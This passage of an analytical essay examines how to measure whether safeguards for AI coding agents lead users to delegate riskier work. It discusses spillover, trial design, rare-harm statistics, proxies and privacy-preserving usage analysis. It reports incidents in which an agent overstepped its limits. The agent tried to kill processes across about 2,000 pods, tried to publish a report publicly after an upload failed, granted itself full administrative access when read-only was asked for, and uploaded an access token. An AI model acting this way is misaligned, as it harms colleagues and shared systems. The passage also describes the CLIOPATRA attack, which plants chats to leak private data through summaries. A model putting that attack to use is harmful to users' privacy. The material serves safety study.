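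Habits can spread between users without a shared file. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which Microsoft engineers first tried Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, between January and April 2026. They compared engineers in the same week and broad division by how many of their colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days. The odds of first use were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it than when none had. That increase would raise a 2% weekly chance of trying the tool to about 6%. The odds were 82% higher when an engineer's direct manager had used it, and 54% higher when at least a quarter of the engineer's reviewing peers had.

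Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that they cannot separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to cluster. A group that builds command-line software might adopt a command-line tool quickly even if its members never spoke. The study also measured first use of a tool, which is not the same as delegating riskier work. Given its findings, I still think spillover is likely enough that analysts should plan for it.

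Random assignment can separate influence from clustering, because it makes the number of a person's colleagues who have the product random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot for office work, compared workers who had many coworkers with licences to workers who had few, and found no significant differences in the product's effect. But even in the "high saturation" teams, only 37% of coworkers had access on average, so the experiment may have been unable to detect an effect on teams.

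### Reviewers who think someone has already checked

A reviewer who believes a classifier has checked the agents' work may read every pull request less carefully, including those from unprotected authors. More harmful changes then get through in both groups, so comparing them does not reveal the increase.

Data from the company that He and colleagues studied show how hard this is to establish. As the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have relaxed because of the automated checks. But each reviewer's load also doubled, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically, so the share with human comments would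 probably have fallen anyway. Practice alone may also make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests approved more of them and commented less as they gained experience.

The logs may not show whether a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 263 merges at a fintech startup, each approved from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using the technical lead's account, and the records cannot show whether the lead or the agent made the decision.

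People who submit work may also respond to a reviewer's safeguard. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests, with 1,902 whose projects did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 8% more pull requests from people and 5% more from bots. The increase for people's pull requests came mainly in the first month and later became a decrease, while the increase for bots' pull requests lasted.

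This could mean that contributors send more work once they know an AI will check it. But nobody randomised adoption, and the count includes only pull requests that the maintainer reviewed, so it would also rise if maintainers adopted the tool as they became more active. The human pull requests also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines, so contributors don't seem to have responded by sending bigger changes.

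### How spillover distorts the estimate

Spillover usually shrinks the measured effect, because unprotected users move in the same direction as protected ones. In an invented example, 3.50% of requested tasks are risky before a safeguard arrives. The safeguard raises this share by 0.35 percentage points among protected users, and their unprotected teammates take on 40% of that response, or 0.14 points. The contrast between them is

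0.35 − 0.14 = 0.21 points

Adding more users makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.35. If the safeguard stops half of harmful actions, the protected users' response cancels 10% of its benefit, but the comparison suggests only 6%. The unprotected teammates also face 4% more risk than before.

Spillover can exaggerate the effect when one colleague takes on more risk and another takes on less. If a developer who gets rollback takes over a teammate's database migrations, the gap in risk between them grows even though the team as a whole takes no more risk. The same thing happens when users move risky work from one product to another. The study of maintainers could have a similar problem if contributors moved their work from other projects to those with an AI reviewer.

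### Direct, spillover and total effects

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with interference, because a vaccinated person may also infect fewer others. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* defines the effects of vaccination by comparing a population in which some people are vaccinated with one in which nobody is, and the same definitions work for teams.

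*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes a two-stage design that Hudgens and Halloran proposed for estimating the effects. Each group is randomly assigned a share of members to treat, and those members are then chosen at random. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial of this kind in Honduras, which randomised villages to a dosage (the share of households to treat) and then randomised households within them. A company could give a safeguard to nobody in some randomly chosen teams, to a random half of the members in others, and to everyone in the rest. The table extends the invented example and again shows the share of requested tasks that are risky.

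| Share of team with the safeguard | Users without it | Users with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50% | – |
| Half | 3.64% | 3.85% |
| All | – | 3.95% |

In the half-protected teams:

- The **direct effect** is the difference between members with and without the safeguard, 3.85 − 3.64 = 0.21 points.
- The **spillover effect** is the difference between their unprotected members and people in teams where nobody has it, 3.64 − 3.50 = 0.14 points.
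- The **total effect** is the difference between their protected members and people in teams where nobody has it, 3.85 − 3.50 = 0.35 points.

A company deciding whether to launch for everyone needs the total effect when everyone has the safeguard, which is 3.95 − 3.50 = 0.45 points. This is larger than 0.35 because each person has more protected colleagues to copy. If the safeguard stops half of harmful actions, the offset share is 13%, about twice the share calculated from the direct effect. A company that needs only this number can leave out the half-protected teams and give the safeguard to either everyone or no one in each team.

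The design relies on partial interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* defines as interference within groups but not between them. At Microsoft, the strongest association was with engineers who shared a manager's manager, a wider group than a single team. If habits spread that far, the company should assign the safeguard to those groups.

Analysts usually also assume that only the share of protected teammates matters, not who they are. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that without an additional assumption like this one, analysts can estimate direct and spillover effects but cannot validly estimate the variance. The assumption is doubtful for software teams, because a technical lead who writes the shared settings file affects everyone and a new hire may affect nobody. One remedy is to randomise leads separately from other members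 and report results for teams with and without a protected lead.

A company that has already randomised individuals can still learn something about spillover. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) shows how to estimate the average direct and indirect effects from a single experiment. Their sum is the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. If half of users have the safeguard, this sum helps predict what would happen at 51%, but the effect of a full launch could be quite different.

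### Using the review network

Where people work across teams, analysts can base the groups on who reviews whose code. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) defines an exposure mapping as a rule that converts everyone's assignments into the kind of exposure each person received. A simple mapping for agents has four categories, based on whether the user has the safeguard and whether at least one reviewing peer does. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted two engineers as reviewing peers if they had exchanged at least three reviews in the 13 weeks before the rollout. Using reviews from before the rollout matters because the safeguard could change who reviews whom.

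Users with more reviewing peers are more likely to have a protected one, even when the safeguard is assigned at random. If half of users get it, a user with one reviewing peer has a 50% chance of having a protected peer, and a user with five has a 97% chance. Well-connected users may do riskier work anyway, so analysts should weight each user by one divided by the probability of the exposure they received. Analysts must exclude users without reviewing peers from this comparison, because they can never have a protected peer.

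*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that the main theoretical results for this method assume a correctly specified exposure mapping. If the mapping is based on the code review network but developers pick up habits in a chat channel instead, it will label some exposed developers as unexposed, and the estimated spillover will probably be too small.

### The cost of assigning whole teams

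Members of a team resemble each other, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from different teams. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each team and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same team. For teams of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The earlier example needed 2,260 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in irreversible actions. With whole teams it would need about 6,550, or 328 teams, in each group.

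The design effect is much greater for larger units. For organisations of 500 people, even a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 11. Such a trial needs many organisations, and adding more people from the same few helps very little.

Assigning individuals does not always require fewer users, though, because spillover shrinks the measured effect, making it harder to detect. In the invented example, the measured effect is 0.21 points when individuals are randomised within teams and 0.45 when fully protected teams are compared with unprotected ones. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the larger effect divides it by (0.45 ÷ 0.21)² = 4.6, while the design effect multiplies it by 2.9. Assigning whole teams would therefore need over a third fewer users, and it would measure the effect that matters for the launch.

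### Harm to colleagues and shared systems

An agent's mistakes can harm people other than the user who delegated the task. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode stopped the commands. If they had run, the user's log might have shown only that they succeeded, while the failures appeared in the job owners' records.

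If analysts count only the harm visible in the delegating user's log, a move to riskier shared systems can look like an improvement. Suppose agents cause ten harms a month, including two on shared systems that don't appear in the log. After a safeguard launches, the agents cause seven harms a month, including four on shared systems. The visible count falls by 63%, from eight to three, but total harm falls by only 30%.

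Counting harm by who suffers it creates another problem in a trial. If protected and unprotected teams use the same database, an outage caused by a protected user affects both, so much of the damage cancels out when analysts compare the two groups. Analysts should count each harm under the trial group of the user whose agent caused it. The company can attach a session identifier to every commit, database change and cloud request so that investigators can trace an incident back to the session. If several agents share one login and leave no identifier, it may be better to give the safeguard at the same time to all the teams that use a system.

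Colleagues can also lose time when there is no incident. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after GitHub Copilot's launch, core contributors to open-source projects wrote less code and reviewed more code written by others. This extra work isn't irreversible harm, so analysts should report it separately from H. But it can also raise H, because a reviewer with more pull requests has less time to find dangerous changes in each one, including those from users without the safeguard.

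## Rare severe harms and the behaviours that stand in for them

Even if investigators can trace every harm to the session that caused it, a trial may contain too few severe harms to compare. Suppose an agent destroys a live database or leaks a company's secrets in one of every 100,000 sessions. A pilot of 10,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of containing no such harm, with or without a safeguard. Analysts therefore use behaviours common enough to measure, such as requests for risky work, as proxies for severe harms, although a proxy can rise while the harm it stands for falls.

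### What a clean record rules out

A record with no harm still puts an upper limit on the risk. If each session has a chance p of severe harm, the chance that n sessions all pass without any is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, to a good approximation,

upper 95% limit = 3 ÷ n

If a harm has not occurred in n independent sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. After 100,000 sessions without the harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such sessions.

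The limit is much higher for less common kinds of work. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 clean sessions touched live systems, the limit for work on live systems is 3 ÷ 2,000, or about one in 667. Users who feel protected may run more of these sessions, so a clean record from cautious use is weak evidence about later harm.

A zero count also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. If a company would detect only half of any severe harms, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

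### How many sessions a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes far more data. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For two rates p1 and p2, a trial with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm needs

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a fall in the rate of severe harm from 1 in 100,000 sessions to 1 in 200,000 requires about 4.7 million sessions per group, with roughly 47 severe harms in one group and 24 in the other. A vendor with millions of weekly users could collect that many. A firm with 800 developers, each running 50 sessions a week, would need about four and a half years to collect enough sessions for both groups.

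Risk compensation could still have occurred even if severe harms clearly halved, from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 sessions. If the safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions, the rate would have fallen to 0.2 had users not changed their behaviour. The offset share is then (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 37.5%.

Self-driving cars raised the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. With human drivers, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

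Kalra and Paddock point out that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars through test driving gets harder as the cars improve, because deaths become rarer. The benchmark also changes, since the American death rate has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Agents accumulate sessions much faster than test cars accumulate miles, but a new model can replace the old one within weeks, and the old record may not apply to it.

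### What a common behaviour offers instead

Detecting a rise in the irreversible share of actions from 0.80% to 0.88% takes about 204,000 actions per group. If each user generates 1,000 actions a week, a group of 204 users would reach that number in one week.

That figure treats the actions as independent, but one user's actions resemble each other. With the spread between users assumed earlier, detecting the same 10% rise takes 14,100 users per group. That is 14 million actions, so the design effect is about 69.

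The proxy still needs far fewer sessions. Detecting a 10% rise in severe harms from 1 in 100,000 sessions would take 165 million sessions per group, or a week of data from 3.3 million users at 50 sessions each, before any allowance for clustering. But the smaller sample doesn't help if the proxy doesn't track what the analyst wants to know.

### What makes a proxy valid

Medical researchers call a proxy for a slower or rarer outcome a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole relationship with the true outcome, so that among patients with the same history of surrogate values, the outcome is equally common with or without the treatment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

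An intervention can improve a surrogate that predicts the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, heart-rhythm disorders associated with cardiac death. The drug won approval on that basis, but later trials found that it raised the risk of cardiac death.

An agent safeguard could produce the same paradox. In the earlier example, a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions replaces a reviewer who missed 10%, so more harmful actions get through. But hasty approvals fall to almost nothing, which looks like an improvement.

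Several proxies together may capture effects that a single proxy misses. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use one set of data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term measures, then estimate the treatment's effect on that prediction. In the simplest version, they multiply the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's coefficient in the prediction regression and add the results.

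In an invented example, each 1-point increase in the percentage of risky tasks is associated with 1.0 additional severe harms per 100,000 tasks, and each 10-point increase in the percentage of hasty approvals is associated with 0.3. If a safeguard raises risky tasks by 2 points and hasty approvals by 10, the index predicts 2 × 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 additional severe harms per 100,000 tasks.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement.

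The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies.
- **Comparability:** the proxies predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the trial.

Comparability, the assumption that the relationship between behaviour and harm is the same in the old and new data, could easily fail for agents. Before a safeguard is introduced, the people who let agents work on live databases may mostly be experts with good backups. If novices start doing so afterwards, each risky task will be more dangerous, on average, than in the old data. Surrogacy, the assumption that the safeguard affects harm only by changing the measured behaviour, is a bigger problem, because safeguards are designed to make the same behaviour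 less harmful.

### When the safeguard breaks the link

A safeguard exists to make the same risky task less harmful. It therefore affects harm directly as well as through users' behaviour, and the old link between the two no longer holds. In this invented example, the safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions and users respond by delegating more risky work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are risky | 4.0% | 6.0% |
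| Risky tasks that end in severe harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Severe harms per 100,000 tasks | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The proxy rises by 50% while harm falls by 70%. An analyst applying the old link between proxy and harm to the new tasks would predict 6.0 severe harms per 100,000, five times the actual rate of 1.2. Users did compensate, but the offset share is only (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ (4.0 − 0.8), or 12.5%.

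Analysts can still use the risky share to measure exposure if they combine it with a separate estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents. The risky share then has to capture only how users respond to the safeguard. This approach assumes that, without the safeguard, tasks with the same risk grade would be equally likely to cause harm in both groups.

To predict harm itself, analysts have to recalibrate the link after launch. The formula that Kalra and Paddock use for precision gives the number of events needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ:

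events = (1.96 ÷ δ)²

Estimating the new rate to within 30% requires observing 43 severe harms, or about 3.6 million tasks at 1.2 harms per 100,000 tasks. If milder harms are 100 times as common, counting them instead would take about 36,000 tasks, but the result applies to severe harms only if the safeguard stops both kinds equally well. Replaying risky tasks in copies of live systems is another way to check.

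One recalibration won't be enough for every later safeguard. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They generally agreed that surrogates perform well only among experiments of the same class, and that they go out of date. A link between a surrogate and a severe harm that was estimated for sandboxes may therefore not hold for rollback.

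A proxy can also stop working once people try to improve it. One of the experts gave the example of a platform that uses activity on day seven to predict activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. If an agent company rewarded teams for a low share of risky requests, the teams might split a database migration into steps that look harmless.

A proxy can agree with the outcome in most cases and still miss many of the rare ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite research on 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that a surrogate index identified 65% of the changes worth launching, and that 79% of those it picked were right. These figures are compatible if most changes aren't worth launching. If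 10 in 100 are, the index finds 6.5 of them, misses 3.5 and wrongly adds 1.7, so it errs in about 5 cases out of 100. If harmful changes are similarly rare, a safety team could miss a third of them and still report about 95% agreement.

The experts also agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. A company that has run several safeguard trials might compare each trial's effect on the surrogate with its effect on harm. Chance then creates a false link between the two, because a group that happens to contain more reckless users will score high on both. The company can remove this error by splitting each trial's users in two and measuring the surrogate in one half and harm in the other.

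### Blocked actions as near misses

Blocked actions resemble near misses in aviation and are far more common than disasters. Anthropic describes two that auto mode stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

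These near misses differ in how close they came to causing harm. Publishing the report would have leaked it immediately, while the excessive access would have caused harm only if someone later misused it. Counting each block as one prevented harm ignores this difference.

Many blocks prevent no harm. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing a false block. Anthropic presents the fact that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block as evidence that the classifier is effective, but the figure is also consistent with the classifier stopping hardly anything dangerous there.

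A stricter classifier inflates the count further. Suppose users' agents take 100,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. The table applies the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's fast filter alone and for the filter followed by the slower check.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and slower check | 8.3 | 400 | 408 |
| Filter alone | 9.3 | 8,499 | 8,508 |

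Dropping the slower check would multiply the number of blocks by 21 without any change in what users or agents did. Someone using blocks to measure risky delegation would then report a very large offset.

The number of blocked actions can mislead even when every block is correct. If a better classifier stops 90 of 100 dangerous attempts instead of 80, near misses rise from 80 to 90 while the attempts that get through, and the harm they cause, fall by half. Retries also raise the count, since an agent that tries the same deletion three times can produce three blocks.

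Analysts should instead count dangerous attempts, whether or not anything stopped them, using the same fixed classifier and human labels for both periods. They should count repeated attempts at the same goal as one.

### When one disaster outweighs the rest

Weighting harms by their cost brings the measure closer to what matters but can make the estimate much noisier. Costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose that of 1,000 harms, 990 cost $1,000 each, nine cost $100,000 each and one costs $10 million. The $10 million harm accounts for 84% of the total. If these harms fall at random into two equal groups, the group with the $10 million harm will appear about 12 times as costly as the other.

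Extreme values also occur in ordinary work data. In the Copilot trials, Cui and colleagues recorded a week in which one Microsoft developer completed 892 pull requests, when the average before the trial was below one. A common remedy is winsorising, which replaces every value above a cap with the cap itself. This suits pull requests better than disasters, because a cap of $100,000 in the example would remove 83% of the cost, all of it from the event the safeguard is most needed to prevent.

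A better method assigns each harm the average cost of its type, estimated from many years or many companies. Every destroyed live database then counts the same, however lucky or unlucky its owner was. The method misses any change in severity within a type, so analysts should also publish the raw counts at each severity level and describe the worst cases individually.

### Precision, early looks and many metrics

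Adjusting for users' behaviour before the launch can roughly halve the sample a trial needs, as mentioned earlier. Analysts subtract the part of each user's outcome that past behaviour predicts:

adjusted outcome = outcome − θ × (user's past value − average past value)

Here θ is the slope from a regression of the outcome on its past value. For severe harms the method barely helps, because almost everyone has a count of zero in both periods. A correlation of 0.05 between past and present counts would reduce the required sample by only 0.25%.

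Even for common outcomes, estimates can remain imprecise after adjusting for each person's usual output. Cui and colleagues made this adjustment when they combined three trials with 4,867 developers, giving more weight to the more precise trials. They estimated that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. One reason for the wide interval is that most developer-weeks had no pull requests, including 63% of those at Microsoft.

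Safety teams will want to look at the results before a trial ends, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a team tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, it has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at about the 1% level each time brings the overall risk back to 5%.

A simple count of severe harms can serve as the alarm. Suppose the old rate implies two in the safeguard group by the halfway point. A company could agree in advance to pause if a sixth occurs by then, which would happen only 1.7% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. It shouldn't conclude from an early look that there is no offset, since users may still be learning to trust the safeguard.

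Measuring many behaviours creates the same problem. If ten independent metrics are each tested at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, so each is tested at 0.5%, and the trial then needs about 70% more users for the same power. Choosing one main metric in advance, such as the risk of requested tasks, avoids most of this increase.

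Correcting for the number of metrics tested makes a real effect easier to miss, so a company that wants to show the absence of risk compensation shouldn't benefit from having tested 50 metrics. It should instead show that every important metric stays below a limit. That claim needs no correction, because it fails if any one metric exceeds its limit.

### What a null result excludes

Because "no significant change" may only mean that the trial was too small, a useful report gives the largest offset share that the data don't exclude. If exposure is k times what it was, and the safeguard stops a share s of harmful actions, then

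offset share = (k − 1) × (1 − s) ÷ s

Suppose a trial estimates that exposure rose by 5%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8% to a rise of 20%. The change is not significant. Putting the upper end, k = 1.20, into the formula gives these limits:

| Share of harmful actions the safeguard stops | Largest offset share not excluded |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 19% | 85% |

A null result that is reassuring for a strong safeguard is almost uninformative for a weak one. Analysts should account for uncertainty in s. If the trial measured only the share of actions that were irreversible, the limit applies only to changes in that share, and users could still have delegated more actions or checked them less.

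In an equivalence test, researchers set the acceptable limit before the trial, then check whether the data rule out anything beyond it. If only an increase matters, this is called a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock suggest one for a policy that would accept self-driving cars slightly worse than human drivers. Suppose a company will tolerate an offset share of 10%. With s = 80%, exposure could rise by 40% before reaching that limit, and about 700 users per group would give 80% power to rule out a rise that large if users' behaviour hasn't changed. With s = 50%, the limit is a 10% rise in exposure, and the trial needs about 11,100 users per group for the same power.

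If analysts know the old rate of harm, they can also use a record with no harms to put an upper limit on the offset share. Suppose the old rate was 1 in 100,000 sessions and the safeguard stops 80% of harms, so the rate would now be 0.2 per 100,000 if users hadn't changed their behaviour. After 300,000 sessions without harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 per 100,000, so a complete offset is still possible. After a million, the upper limit is 0.3 per 100,000, which means an offset share of at most 12.5%. But even with no compensation, there would be only a 14% chance of seeing no harms in a million sessions.

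### Incident lists without a count of sessions

Companies sometimes publish incidents instead of rates. Anthropic describes an internal log of misbehaviour by agents, including uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and attempting migrations on a live database. Such cases show how harm can happen, but Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions they came from, so readers can't calculate a rate.

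The number of recorded incidents can rise while the risk per session falls. Suppose a company records 12 incidents in 2 million sessions before a safeguard is introduced and 18 in 4 million sessions afterwards. The count has risen by 50%, but the recorded rate per session has fallen by 25%. If staff also reported 30% of incidents in the second period, up from 20% in the first, the true rate has halved.

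Drug regulators have faced this problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under official guidance, companies should not use these reporting rates to state how common a side effect is. For an effect that appeared only after approval, companies instead apply the rule of three to the patients in the original trials. This can make an effect that no trial participant had look more common than it is.

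A company can learn more from its severe incidents by comparing them with a random sample of ordinary sessions. If a safeguard was on in 24 of 40 severe incidents and in 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the odds of an incident with the safeguard are (24 ÷ 16) ÷ (800 ÷ 200) = 0.375 times the odds without it, even though most of the incidents happened with it on. Users' choice of when to switch it on could still explain the difference, and the comparison works only if the company records every severe incident in the same way whether or not the safeguard was on.

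## What privacy-preserving analysis can and cannot show

Most of the measures described so far depend on detailed records of what people ask their agents to do. These records can contain customers' names, unreleased code and passwords, so companies restrict who may read them and usually publish only totals. This protects users but can hide the changes that would reveal an offset.

### From conversations to counts

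Many of Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude come from Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024) and that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
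3. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations. If a question has fixed answers, such as yes or no, Clio counts the answers. Anthropic has not published the minimum group sizes.

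Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations from 20 known categories, and it categorized 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information at the start and 1.5% still did after the first step. A model that had been 98% accurate on a separate test found no private information in the final descriptions.

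These tests used chats, and agent sessions are often longer and more varied. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, sometimes leaving out part of what the user had asked for. The model tended to keep the most harmful requests, but a request to migrate a live database doesn't look harmful, so the summary could easily omit it.

### What minimum group sizes hide

An offset may appear first in rare, dangerous tasks, which minimum group sizes remove from the results. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. If database migrations quadrupled from 10 to 40 in the sample after a safeguard launched, they still would not appear in the results.

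The minimum group size can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the visible risky groups contain 900 conversations throughout, and another risky group grows from 40 conversations, which is below the minimum, to 60, which is above it. The visible total rises from 900 to 960, or 6.7%, while the true total rises only from 940 to 960, or 2.1%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish. A change in one group's size may therefore not reflect a change in use. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers. For example, an analyst could ask whether the user requested an irreversible action, with "can't tell" as an option. In a sample of 250,000 sessions, an answer that applied to only 0.1%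 would cover 250 sessions, well above a minimum of 50.

Results still depend heavily on how a category is worded and which unit is counted. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford laboratory found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of Claude conversations. Anthropic's own study classified only 0.8% of API tool calls as irreversible. Both figures may be right, but they would give very different baselines for measuring an offset.

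Minimum cluster sizes limit what Anthropic publishes more than what it can find out. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without these minimums, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. It could look for rare risky tasks in the same way.

### Whether summaries can leak

Removing names and small groups doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and mixed artificial medical chats with public ones. They then planted chats designed to make the summaries repeat a target's private details. When Claude models ran the copy and the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000.

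Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system because the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when a study would sample traffic, and enough of those chats would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately rule out planted chats, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance.

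The Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, but plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which would hide more of the rare tasks.

### Differential privacy

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number by subtraction. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the last must show high. Differential privacy prevents this kind of exact deduction by adding random noise, and it limits how much any one record can affect the published result. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Urania*, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

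Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The company has to decide whether a record means one action, one conversation or everything a user does.

A company can protect a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can add to the count, divided by ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale.

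Suppose a company treats everything one user does in a week as a single record and counts at most 50 irreversible actions per user. With ε = 1, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 50 × √2 = 71. In one week, 100 users without a safeguard take 800 irreversible actions and 100 users with it take 880. The noise in the difference between the two published counts has a standard deviation of 71 × √2 = 100, so the true difference of 80 can't be reliably distinguished from noise. If the groups were 100 times larger and acted at the same rates, the true difference would be 8,000 and the standard deviation of the noise would still be 100.

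In the small groups, ordinary variation between users would have hidden the difference anyway. If users' capped counts have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the totals for two groups of 100 has a standard deviation of about 210. Privacy noise matters more when large groups take rare actions. If each group had 10,000 users and the same totals of 800 and 880 actions, with almost no user taking more than one, chance variation in the difference would be only about 40, less than the privacy noise of 100. Lowering the cap to five actions per user would cut the privacy noise to 10.

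But a low cap hides how heavy users respond. If the cap is 50, someone who goes from 60 irreversible actions to 120 counts as 50 both times. Raising the cap to 200 would capture the change but quadruple the noise.

Every further statistic about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. A difference-in-differences estimate needs counts for each group before and after the launch. To keep the total at ε = 1, the company could use ε = 0.5 for each period. The noise would then be 141 on each count and 283 on the final estimate.

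Summaries of text lose even more information. Liu and colleagues built a differentially private version of a simplified Clio. Moving from their weakest to their strongest privacy setting cut the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300 and the share of topics recovered from 72% to 8%. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model build categories from common keywords. Under strict privacy, its categories become broader rather than partly random, but it still removes rare keywords, which may be the only sign of a new kind of risky task.

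Liu and colleagues' system protects one conversation at a time. If a user has 20 conversations, each protected with ε = 1, the guarantee for the user weakens to ε = 20. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) avoids this by limiting each user's total contribution before adding noise. Strong protection of single conversations can also make results less precise. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) kept the total ε at or below 0.04, and the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded different kinds of request.

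### Who can observe what

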